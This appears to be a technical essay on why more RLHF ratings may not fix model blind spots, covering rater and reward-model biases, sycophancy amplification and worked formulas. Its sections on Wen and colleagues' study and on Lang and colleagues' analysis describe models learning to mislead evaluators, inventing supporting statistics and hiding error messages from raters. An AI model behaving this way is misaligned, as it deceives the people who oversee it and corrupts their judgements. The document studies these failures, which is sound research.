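Calibration measures the probabilities inside a model, but a user sees only the text. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if it states all 50 answers flatly, the user can't tell that any are doubtful. Raters also see only the text, so their ratings can affect how confident a model sounds whether or not its internal probabilities are accurate.

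Reward models seem to favour a confident tone. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on correct and incorrect answers, with and without an expression of uncertainty. A good reward model should penalise a wrong answer less if it expresses uncertainty, but all of the models significantly preferred the wrong answer stated flatly. When the correct answer was the hedged one, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that Leng and colleagues had earlier found the same bias and concluded that it trains the language model to be overconfident.

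A rater bias toward confident answers could make blind spots harder to remove. Suppose a user who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash. One answer recommends walking without hesitation, and another recommends driving but adds that the user may have meant something else. The second answer is right, but raters could still score it lower because it sounds less certain.

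DeVilling goes further, arguing that RLHF is indifferent to truth by design because raters reward fluency and helpfulness. The argument is philosophical and offers no new data, and the rating studies contradict its strongest form. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered ratings, and Sharma and colleagues found that truthful answers had an advantage in the comparisons they analysed. Raters do reward truth when they can recognise it, but they often can't recognise it.

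Overconfidence doesn't depend on human ratings, either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no raters, made models more overconfident about mathematics. The models were already badly calibrated before this training, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) above 0.3. The good calibration of base models on multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't extend to every task. Checkable rewards can encourage bluffing, as many benchmarks do. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn zero, guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

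### A preference for familiar text

Someone who asks ChatGPT for a joke about coffee several times will probably get much the same joke each time. One explanation is that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters choose conventional answers over unusual ones of equal quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias.

They tested for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and used a base model's probabilities to measure how typical each answer was. Leaving out noise, their formula for the score is

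$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y\mid x)$$

Here *r*<sub>true</sub> is how useful the answer really is, π<sub>0</sub> is the probability that the base model gives it, and α is the strength of the bias. If raters cared only about usefulness, α would be zero. The estimate of α was 0.57 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, each plus or minus 0.07. At 0.57, if one answer's tokens are typically 2.7 times as probable as the other's, the Bradley–Terry rule predicts that it wins about 64% of comparisons.

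Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality. The more predictable one may also be clearer or better organised, in which case raters would be right to prefer it, and part of α would measure good judgement.

Putting this score into the exact solution for the tuned model shows what the bias does. If the base model is also the starting point for tuning, the solution becomes

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\; e^{\beta\, r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}$$

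Tuning now raises each old probability to a power greater than one, which favours answers that were already common. Suppose the base model knows five equally good coffee jokes and tells one of them 40% of the time and each of the others 15%. If αβ = 1, the favourite rises to 64%. If αβ = 3, it rises to 93%. (The measured values of α can't go straight into this formula, because the researchers averaged the log-probability over the tokens of each answer, while the formula uses the total.)

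This accounts well for stock jokes, where many answers are equally good. It could also make the car wash error harder to remove. If a model starts with odds of 130 to 1 in favour of walking and αβ is 0.5, the bias alone raises the odds to nearly 1,500 to 1, which the right answer's advantage has to overcome.

Typicality bias doesn't explain the poems so easily. It might explain why a model rhymes when asked for a poem with no further instructions, if the base model usually rhymes. But in Heuser's test, the base version of Llama rarely rhymed when continuing postwar poems. Raising its probabilities to a higher power should have made rhyme even rarer, yet tuning made it much more common, so something must have favoured rhyme itself.

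Tuned models can still produce much of the variety of their base models. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several answers with the probability of each, instead of a single answer, the creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. By their measure, this recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

Other researchers disagree about where in training the variety disappears. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that instruction tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it, but also that Hamilton and Mimno traced one stock pattern, stories involving a lighthouse and someone called Elias, to 3,053 stories in the data used to tune one open model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage differs between model families, and that some models' output is more varied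 than it should be. It adds that a reward model that estimated raters' preferences perfectly could still preserve typicality bias, and that the problem persists as the preference data grow.

### Training a model to convince evaluators

A model trained for high ratings might learn to make the mistakes that raters overlook. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, the model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. In the second, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average).

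The researchers used two models with about 7 billion parameters, trained first to imitate good answers and then by reinforcement learning. For QuALITY they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of passage and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated a human checker. Evaluators in a pilot study had tried an average of only about 2.4 simple tests on each program, so in training a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

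The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge answers the model wrote before and after the reinforcement learning. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Neither group knew which version of the model had written an answer, and both earned more for correct judgements.

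| Task and source of reward | Change in approval, in points | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, but people approved their answers more often. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. False approvals rose by 24.1 points in the first row and 18.3 in the third. Readers in the first setting did worse than a coin toss, which would be wrong half the time.

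Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the later version, so a few gullible people can't account for the increase. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the later version, compared with 540 seconds on each from the earlier one.

The later models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Their programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

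Other researchers later examined the code and found problems not mentioned in the paper. During training on QuALITY, the reward models weren't given the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right. The model being trained was given only the first 482 tokens of the passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. It could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and could raise its score only by sounding more persuasive.

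The critics reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. With the original code, they reproduced the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose to about 70%. When they went back to shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

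The original team replied that it had deliberately limited the reward models to represent people who don't have time to check a long passage. The team also said that reinforcement learning software commonly cuts inputs short, and that it had never prompted its models to deceive or directly rewarded them for doing so. It still considered the effect unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

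The critics are right about the size of the effect on QuALITY. A model without access to most of the passage lacks the knowledge it needs, so its errors aren't blind spots, and the 24.1-point rise is a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. But the critics reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They thought the cuts in the programming task, which affected about a third of the problems, probably didn't cause most of the effect there, so the 18.3-point rise on that task is better evidence of what ordinary RLHF does.

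The team's defence also describes a real situation. A rater who doesn't notice that the car has to be at the car wash is like a reward model that isn't given the passage. Neither can check the fact that decides the answer, so both judge the answer by how convincing it sounds. Training on those judgements rewards a language model for becoming more convincing, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

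### Errors in learning from the ratings

A reward model can also get people's preferences wrong. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this with five features common in machine-written text: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they used a language model to write two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

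The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since people disagree with one another and a majority of three is a noisy measure, but the errors were also systematic. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people, so the reward models favoured features that people slightly disliked.

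The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 13% of the time on lists. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people liked lists nearly as much. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues likewise found that human evaluators and leading reward models share strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis, so some surface preferences do come from people.

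The others probably come from patterns in the training data. In 2,500 comparisons from the data behind all four reward models, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. A technical answer may often win because it is more precise or better informed. But a reward model is trained only on which answer won, so it can learn to reward the jargon itself. When the researchers added jargon and changed little else, people did not prefer the version with jargon, but the reward models still rewarded it. Different people judged the training data and the test pairs, so differences in taste might explain part of the gap.

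Even if raters judge every comparison correctly, the resulting reward model could have blind spots where it favours the wrong answer. If direct, practical answers usually deserve to win, the model may learn to favour them even when the question rests on a false premise. More comparisons of the same kind might not help, since directness and quality would go together in the new data too. The developer would need comparisons in which the direct answer is the worse one.

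Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't avoid the problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These judges chose the flattering version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The four reward models chose it about as often as people did, so the AI judges were worse than the reward models on flattery.

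The instructions to an AI judge can add a bias that the developer probably didn't intend. In one experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a judge scored a small Llama model's answers using rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the rubrics played those values down. The researchers had deliberately searched for values that would increase inappropriate agreement. Values picked at random sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

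If the fault comes from how a model learns from ratings, a developer can sometimes fix it without new ratings. *One Bias After Another* reports that an intervention based on a reward model's internal activity significantly reduced its preference for confident wrong answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead changed the data, taking existing comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature and having GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. For example, the rejected answer might be full of jargon while the chosen one stayed plain. They then trained the reward models further on these counter-examples and some ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

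After the repair, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the reward models did about as well as before on a general benchmark. The repair worked where the reward models had differed most from people. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, and flattery slightly less, so training them to score both lower was an over-correction. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only the reward models, not whether a language model trained against a repaired one would write better answers.

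## Can more ratings correct what raters get wrong? The argument step by step

Collecting more ratings averages out some of the errors that raters make and leaves others in place. The argument that blind spots survive more training has four steps:

1. On some prompts, raters tend to prefer an answer that misses the point over one that doesn't.
2. A reward model trained on their choices gives the off-point answer a higher score.
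3. Tuning the language model for a high score makes the off-point answer more common.
4. More training of the same kind therefore entrenches the blind spot.

"More training of the same kind" means either more comparisons from similar raters or further optimisation against the same reward model. Steps 2 and 3 are largely mathematical, and researchers have proved versions of them under idealised assumptions. Step 1 is a claim about how people behave, so it may hold only for some kinds of prompt.

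### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has two answers, one right and one off-point, and 60% of raters choose the off-point one. A reward model that fits their choices exactly under the Bradley–Terry rule scores the off-point answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 points higher than the right one.

Suppose also that the starting model gives the off-point answer 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Tuning multiplies those odds by *e* raised to 0.405β, which equals 1.5 raised to β. The tuned model then gives the off-point answer 65% of the time at β = 5 and 94% of the time at β = 10, even though two in five raters chose the right answer.

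| Share of raters choosing the off-point answer | Its lead in score | Off-point rate at β = 1 | At β = 5 | At β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.405 | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 53% | +0.120 | 22% | 31% | 45% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 45% | −0.201 | 17% | 8% | 3% |

Strong optimisation entrenches the blind spot if 40% of raters choose the right answer, but nearly eliminates it if 55% do.

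More ratings can't produce that change. They only make the bad result more predictable. If the true share is 60%, a sample of 1,000 ratings will usually give an estimate between 57% and 63%, and at β = 10 the off-point rate could be anywhere from 81% to 98%. A million ratings narrow the estimate to between 59.9% and 60.1%, and the off-point rate to between 93% and 94%.

Repeating the process makes the problem worse. If the tuned model becomes the starting model for a second round, two rounds at β = 5 have the same effect as one round at β = 10, provided the raters' preferences stay the same. The new comparisons are also less useful. When the starting model is off-point 20% of the time, 32% of randomly drawn pairs contain one answer of each kind. When it is off-point 94% of the time, only 12% do, and the other pairs provide no evidence about which kind is better.

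### When optimisation amplifies a failure

A real model can give many answers to a prompt, and the scores of those answers vary. For this general case, Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimisation makes a behaviour more common. They were studying sycophancy, but their main theorem applies to any behaviour that can be measured in an answer.

Let *g* be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour, such as recommending a walk to the car wash, and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *g* is then how often the model does it. For the exact solution to the tuning problem, the change in that average is

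$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g]\;=\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\big(g,\;e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

Cov is the covariance over the answers of the starting model, π<sub>0</sub>. It is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. *Z* is the average of *e*<sup>βr</sup> over the same answers. The behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to have a larger *e*<sup>βr</sup>, and less common if they tend to have a smaller one.

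The proof starts from the fact that tuning multiplies each answer's probability by *e*<sup>βr</sup>/*Z*. The new average of *g* is therefore the old average of the product *g* *e*<sup>βr</sup>, divided by *Z*. Subtracting the old average of *g* leaves the covariance of *g* and *e*<sup>βr</sup> under the old probabilities, divided by *Z*.

When an answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, the formula becomes

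$$\text{change in rate}\;=\;\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the starting rate of the behaviour and *p*<sub>0</sub> is 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>. The average of *e*<sup>βr</sup> is *m*<sub>1</sub> among answers that show the behaviour and *m*<sub>0</sub> among the rest. In the worked example at β = 10, *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.2, *m*<sub>1</sub> is 57.7, *m*<sub>0</sub> is 1 and *Z* is 12.3. The change is 0.735, so the off-point rate rises from 20% to 94%.

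When β is small, *e*<sup>βr</sup> is close to 1 + βr, so the direction depends on which group has the higher average score. As β grows, the exponential gives more weight to the best-scoring answers, and a few of them can reverse the direction. Shapira and colleagues give a general example. As a numerical example, suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1. Of its corrections, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3. At β = 1, the model agrees 70% of the time. At β = 3, it agrees only 20% of the time, because the corrections that score 3 have become common.

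Step 3 therefore does not always hold. More optimisation can remove a failure that less optimisation made worse, if the starting model sometimes gives an excellent answer and the reward model scores that answer far above the rest.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N selection, which depends on an answer's rank among the starting model's answers, not on its score. If every off-point answer scores slightly higher than every right one, the user gets a right answer only when all N samples are right. If 20% of the starting model's answers are off-point, choosing the highest-scoring of 4 answers raises that rate to 59%, and choosing from 16 raises it to 97%. The size of the lead makes no difference, so in this simple case a preference shared by 51% of raters raises the off-point rate as much as one shared by 90%. Real scores overlap, which weakens the effect.

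### From raters' choices to scores

Step 2 needs a measure of how far raters lean towards the wrong kind of answer. Shapira and colleagues use only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. For each mixed pair they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then average over the pairs:

$$B(x)\;=\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

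*y*<sub>1</sub> is an agreeing answer to the prompt *x*, *y*<sub>0</sub> is a correcting one, and *P* is the share of all raters who would choose *y*<sub>1</sub>. If the Bradley–Terry rule describes the raters perfectly and the reward model has unlimited data, *B* equals the difference between the average scores of the two groups. In the worked example, *B* is 0.405. The theorem describes the bias that remains after sampling nohas gone, so more ratings bring a reward model closer to it.

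*B* can be negative even when most raters prefer agreement, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, and the other 10% win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreeing answers then win 63% of comparisons overall, but *B* is −0.16. Very weak tuning would make agreement slightly rarer, while tuning at β = 1 would make it more common because most agreeing answers outscore the corrections.

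Real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that allows for error. Suppose all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by 2 percentage points on average. A *B* above 0.22 then guarantees that agreeing answers get the higher average score. The lead of 0.405 in the worked example is large enough, but the lead of 0.12 from a 53% preference isn't, so in that case the reward model might score the right answer higher.

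### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement in practice, using factual questions from public tests including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

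The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged in size from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

The researchers then divided the prompts by whether agreeing with the user's mistake or correcting it had scored higher, and applied best-of-N selection to a different model's answers. A larger N made the model agree with the mistake more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on those where correction had. The same model was also more sycophantic after tuning with reinforcement learning than before.

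These results support step 3, since a gap in score measured on one model's answers predicted how another model's behaviour would change. The same reward model measured the gap and did the selecting, so the results are weaker evidence on whether human raters caused the gap. They also show that the argument doesn't hold for 60% to 70% of the prompts tested, where correction scored at least as high on average and stronger optimisation would usually help.

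The 30% to 40% figure is uncertain. The researchers got the two sets of answers by telling the model either to support the user's view without admitting it could be wrong, or to put factual accuracy first. The agreeing answers may therefore have sounded more encouraging or more certain, and the researchers didn't control for tone or length. Some prompts were also odd tests of truthfulness, such as one that asked "What is your favorite color?" and had the user suggest blue.

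### A penalty that stops the failure growing

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to tuning that would stop it from increasing sycophancy. Among all models that agree with users' mistakes no more often than the starting model did, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary tuning would have produced. There is exactly one, and a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer to a prompt with a false view:

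$$\lambda\;=\;\max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

If tuning wouldn't increase agreement, the penalty is zero. In the worked example the penalty is 0.405, which equals the lead the raters gave the off-point answer. The two answers then have equal scores, so the off-point rate stays at the starting model's 20% however large β is. A developer who wanted the rate to fall would need a larger penalty.

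A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of resources and might not carry over to new prompts, so they also describe a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false view. They didn't test either version, but they report that Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score.

Both versions need a detector for answers that agree with the user, and a way to know that the user's view is false. The detector will make mistakes, and tuning a model against it rewards answers that exploit those mistakes. The task is at least well defined for sycophancy, because the user has stated a view. To apply the same penalty to the car wash question, a developer would need a program that detects answers in which the car stays at home. A developer who could write such a program for hidden requirements in general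 would already have solved the hardest part of the problem.

### Too few ratings of the right kind

A reward model can favour the wrong answer because a prompt is rare, and in that case more data of the same kind helps. Suppose raters choose the right answer to such a prompt 60% of the time, but the preference data contain only ten relevant ratings. The right answer then loses or ties 37% of the time. With 100 ratings this happens about 3% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost never does.

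The cost depends on how the developer collects the ratings. If one comparison in 100,000 concerns the relevant kind of prompt, a million comparisons will include about ten. Collecting 1,000 without targeting those prompts would take 100 million comparisons, or $100 million at a dollar each. A developer who knew which prompts were missing could collect 1,000 for $1,000. A blind spot can therefore look permanent when the only problem is that raters have seen too few of the relevant prompts.

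### Errors that raters share

More ratings don't remove an error that most raters make. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe how even a small shared error can spread. They worry that tired or distressed raters might start to prefer emotionally validating answers. They present this as a hypothesis, without measurements, but their arithmetic applies to any error that pushes ratings in one direction.

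Suppose raters would normally split evenly between two answers, but a fifth of the ratings come from people who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose one of them. The overall split becomes 53 to 47, which gives that answer a lead of 0.12 points. If the starting model gave that answer 20% of the time, tuning at β = 10 would raise this to 45%, as the table above shows. The result is the same whether or not those raters work independently, because their error shifts the average.

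Raters who share an employer, instructions and working conditions also give less independent information than their number suggests. A formula from survey statistics estimates how much:

$$N_{\text{eff}}\;=\;\frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*N* is the total number of raters, with one rating each, *n* is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between ratings within a group. With five groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, 1,000 raters are worth only about 48 independent ones. If each group grew to 20,000, the 100,000 raters would be worth about 50. Recruiting from new groups would help much more. The value of 0.1 is illustrative, since Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk found no direct measurement of this correlation for preference data.

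The usual quality checks may miss shared errors, because raters who make the same mistake agree with each other. Written instructions don't reliably prevent these errors either. Lambert notes that many biases fall outside the criteria a developer would think to give raters, and mentions prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the choice too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that tired or unmotivated raters may default to the longer answer, and that new biases may matter as models improve and their answers become harder to judge. If so, raters who are good enough for today's models might make more shared errors with later ones.

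Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings encourage sycophancy most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. A user who makes a mistake in the prompt will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, while a separate rater may not share the mistake. The conjecture fits the pattern in the Chatbot Arena data, where users judged replies to their own messages, but nobody appears to have tested it by changing only who does the rating.

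Disagreement about values is a different problem from rater error. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that ten or a hundred times more data won't bring proportional gains in representing the world's population fairly while resisting manipulation. Their argument concerns people who want different things from a model, whereas raters who want their car washed but choose the answer that leaves it at home have made a mistake by their own standards.

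### Facts that raters can't see

Even a careful rater can be wrong if part of what happened is hidden. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. If an installation fails, the log normally shows an error. But the assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages, and the log then looks as if the assistant had never tried to install anything.

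Their imaginary rater is quite sensible. After reading the log, the rater considers everything that might have happened, weighs each possibility by how likely it seems, and judges the assistant by the average value:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)\;=\;\sum_{s'} B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Here *s* is what the assistant did and *o*(*s*) is what the rater saw. *B* is the probability the rater gives to each possible course of events *s*′, and *G* is how good *s*′ would be. Standard RLHF treats the rater's judgement as a judgement of *s* itself. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, RLHF therefore favours whatever behaviour looks best to the rater, assuming that the same events always produce the same log.

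Suppose the rater values an untouched system at 0, a visible failure at −1 and a hidden failure at −2, because hiding an error makes it harder to fix. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log hides a failure, a silent log is worth −0.4. That is better than the −1 for an honest error message, so training rewards the assistant for hiding the error, even though the rater considers a hidden failure the worst outcome. Training would stop rewarding this only if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 50%.

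Lang and colleagues prove that whenever this training leads to worse behaviour than the rater would have wanted with full information, the behaviour has at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, where the rater overestimates the results by more than they would with the best behaviour. The other is overjustification, where the assistant gives something up to keep the rater from underestimating it. In their example, an assistant produces a long log that the rater doesn't want, because a suspicious rater would take a short one to mean that the assistant had skipped the work.

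They tested both cases with simulated raters. In the first, the trained assistant switched between hiding errors and reporting them exactly where the mathematics predicted. In the second, the predictions were right in all but four of the tested settings. The test problems were deliberately tiny, with only a few possible actions, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often it occurs in language models.

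A developer who knows what the rater saw and believed can sometimes correct for it. When Lang and colleagues built this information into the training, the assistant found the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, the ratings didn't contain the necessary information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant discards errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the rater minds errors being discarded.

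Few blind spots fit this model exactly. A rater who thinks about the car wash question can see, without further information, that the car has to be there. A question about an invented treaty fits better, since a rater who can't look it up has to judge the answer by how plausible it sounds. Letting raters look things up would provide information that more ratings can't, but the raters also have to use it. The crowdworkers who found so few errors in assertive answers had been told to check facts online.

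### Right answers that nobody offers

Raters can only choose between the answers they are shown, which usually come from the starting model. If that model answers a prompt correctly once in 10,000 attempts, the right answer will appear about 200 times in a million comparisons of two answers each. In the other comparisons, both answers are wrong. If one recommends walking to the car wash for the exercise and the other recommends walking there to save fuel, the rater's choice shows which of the two is better but provides no direct information about the right answer.

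*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem through coverage, measured by the largest ratio between an answer's probability in a tuned model and its probability in the model that supplied the comparisons. If the original model gives an answer once in 10,000 times and the desired model gives it almost every time, the ratio is nearly 10,000, so the existing data cover the desired model very poorly.

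They prove that direct preference optimisation needs this ratio to stay within a limit for every model that training could produce, while reinforcement learning with a reward model needs this only for models close to the starting one. This is because reinforcement learning generates new answers during training and can apply the KL penalty to them directly. Direct preference optimisation works only from the recorded pairs, so it can drift towards strange answers that appear in none of them.

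The KL penalty that prevents this drift also makes it hard to raise the probability of a rare right answer. For that probability to rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, β times the answer's lead in score must reach 9.2. If 90% of raters prefer the answer, β has to be about 4, but if only 60% do, β has to be about 23. This assumes that training generates the answer often enough to score it.

Training can sometimes make an answer more likely even if no rater has seen it. A network uses the same parameters for many answers, so a change that makes two bad answers less likely can make a better one more likely. Song and colleagues show that this can happen if the model relates the answers in the right way. They use this to explain why, as others had noticed, direct preference optimisation often lowers the probability of both the preferred answer and the rejected one. If the model doesn't relate the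 answers in the right way, the lost probability can go to a worse answer.

### Whether good ratings elsewhere can help

The worked example considers only one prompt, but a reward model learns from all of its comparisons. If raters judge most questions about errands correctly, the model might learn what they were trying to reward and apply it to the car wash question, even where the raters were wrong.

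OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested something similar by training strong models (students) on labels from weaker ones (supervisors). It measured how much of the gap each student closed between its supervisor's score and the score it could have reached with correct labels. If those two scores are 60% and 80%, a student that scores 70% has closed half the gap. Students almost always did better than their supervisors, and on standard language tasks the largest students often closed more than half the gap.

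On the most relevant task, predicting people's choices in the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually closed only about 10% of the gap between their supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy they could reach with correct labels. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through all the labels once. Since it hadn't yet seen any label twice, new labels from the same flawed source were making it worse. With unlimited labels, a student that simply fitted them would copy its supervisor perfectly, including the mistakes.

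Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, which is a point in favour of better base models. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions also helped greatly on the language tasks. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, it raised the typical share of the gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Whether a student copies an error seems to depend on how easy the error is to learn. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work in which a strong model beats its supervisor because it can't fit the supervisor's mistakes. Random slips are hard to fit, but any large network could learn simple rules like "poems that rhyme are better" or "confident answers are better". Human errors may be even easier to copy than the errors in the OpenAI experiment, because language models have learned from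 so much human writing.

Success on familiar data can also be misleading. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models (students) on labels from weaker models (supervisors), then tested them on other preference datasets meant to capture the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. One Qwen student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. Some students did worse than their supervisors on the new data. Keeping the student's internal activity close to that of the original model usually helped, but one student trained this way still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on a new dataset. A developer who checks a reward model only on held-out comparisons from the same source could therefore miss a blind spot.

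### Whether a confident starting model is safe

If the starting model almost never gives the off-point answer, tuning has little to amplify. In the formula for the change in rate, *p*<sub>1</sub> is then close to zero, which Shapira and colleagues say effectively eliminates the effect. Better base models should give the right answer this reliably on more questions, even if the ratings stay the same.

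How much protection this gives depends on β. If the starting model is off-point 1% of the time and 60% of raters prefer the off-point answer, tuning raises the rate to only 1.5% at β = 1, but to 37% at β = 10. Starting from 0.1%, the rate at β = 10 is about 5%. So a very confident model is fairly safe, but one that gets the answer right nearly every time can still go off-point often under strong optimisation. The base version of Llama 3.1 had a 10% rate of rhyme on postwar poems, so there was already plenty for tuning to amplify.

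If a model starts with a strong preference for a wrong answer, such as walking to the car wash to get a car washed, that preference could survive training on accurate ratings.

### Whether raters are to blame at all

Some unhelpful or untrue answers may go against what raters want, because the model predicted badly which answer people would rate highly. Better models make fewer such mistakes, so on this view many present failures should fade as models improve, and step 1 doesn't apply to them.

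This is plausible for some blind spots. Most people in Opper's poll chose to drive to the car wash, so a reward model that scored walking higher would incorrectly predict people's preferences, much like the reward models that gave higher scores to jargon and vague answers.

A developer could separate the two causes by showing raters the model's usual wrong answer beside a right one, written out in full. If most raters choose the right one, the problem is how the model learned from ratings or which answers it had to learn from. If most choose the wrong one, a reward model that predicts ratings more accurately will make the problem worse, because it will reproduce the raters' mistake more faithfully.

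There is little evidence on whether larger reward models help. Shapira and colleagues tested three, which favoured agreement on a similar share of prompts even though the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. But the three came from different developers, had different training data, and are all small by current standards.

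## What happened when training was scaled up

Researchers who scale up training usually report an average over hundreds or thousands of test questions, and that average can rise while a rare failure stays as common as before. If one question in a thousand resembles the car wash question and a model gets all of those wrong, fixing every one would raise its average by a tenth of a point. Most gains in the scaling experiments are between one and five points. They show whether a kind of training still improves answers in general, but not whether it removed a blind spot. Only a few of the tests come closer to showing whether a blind spot was removed.

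### Optimising further against the same reward model

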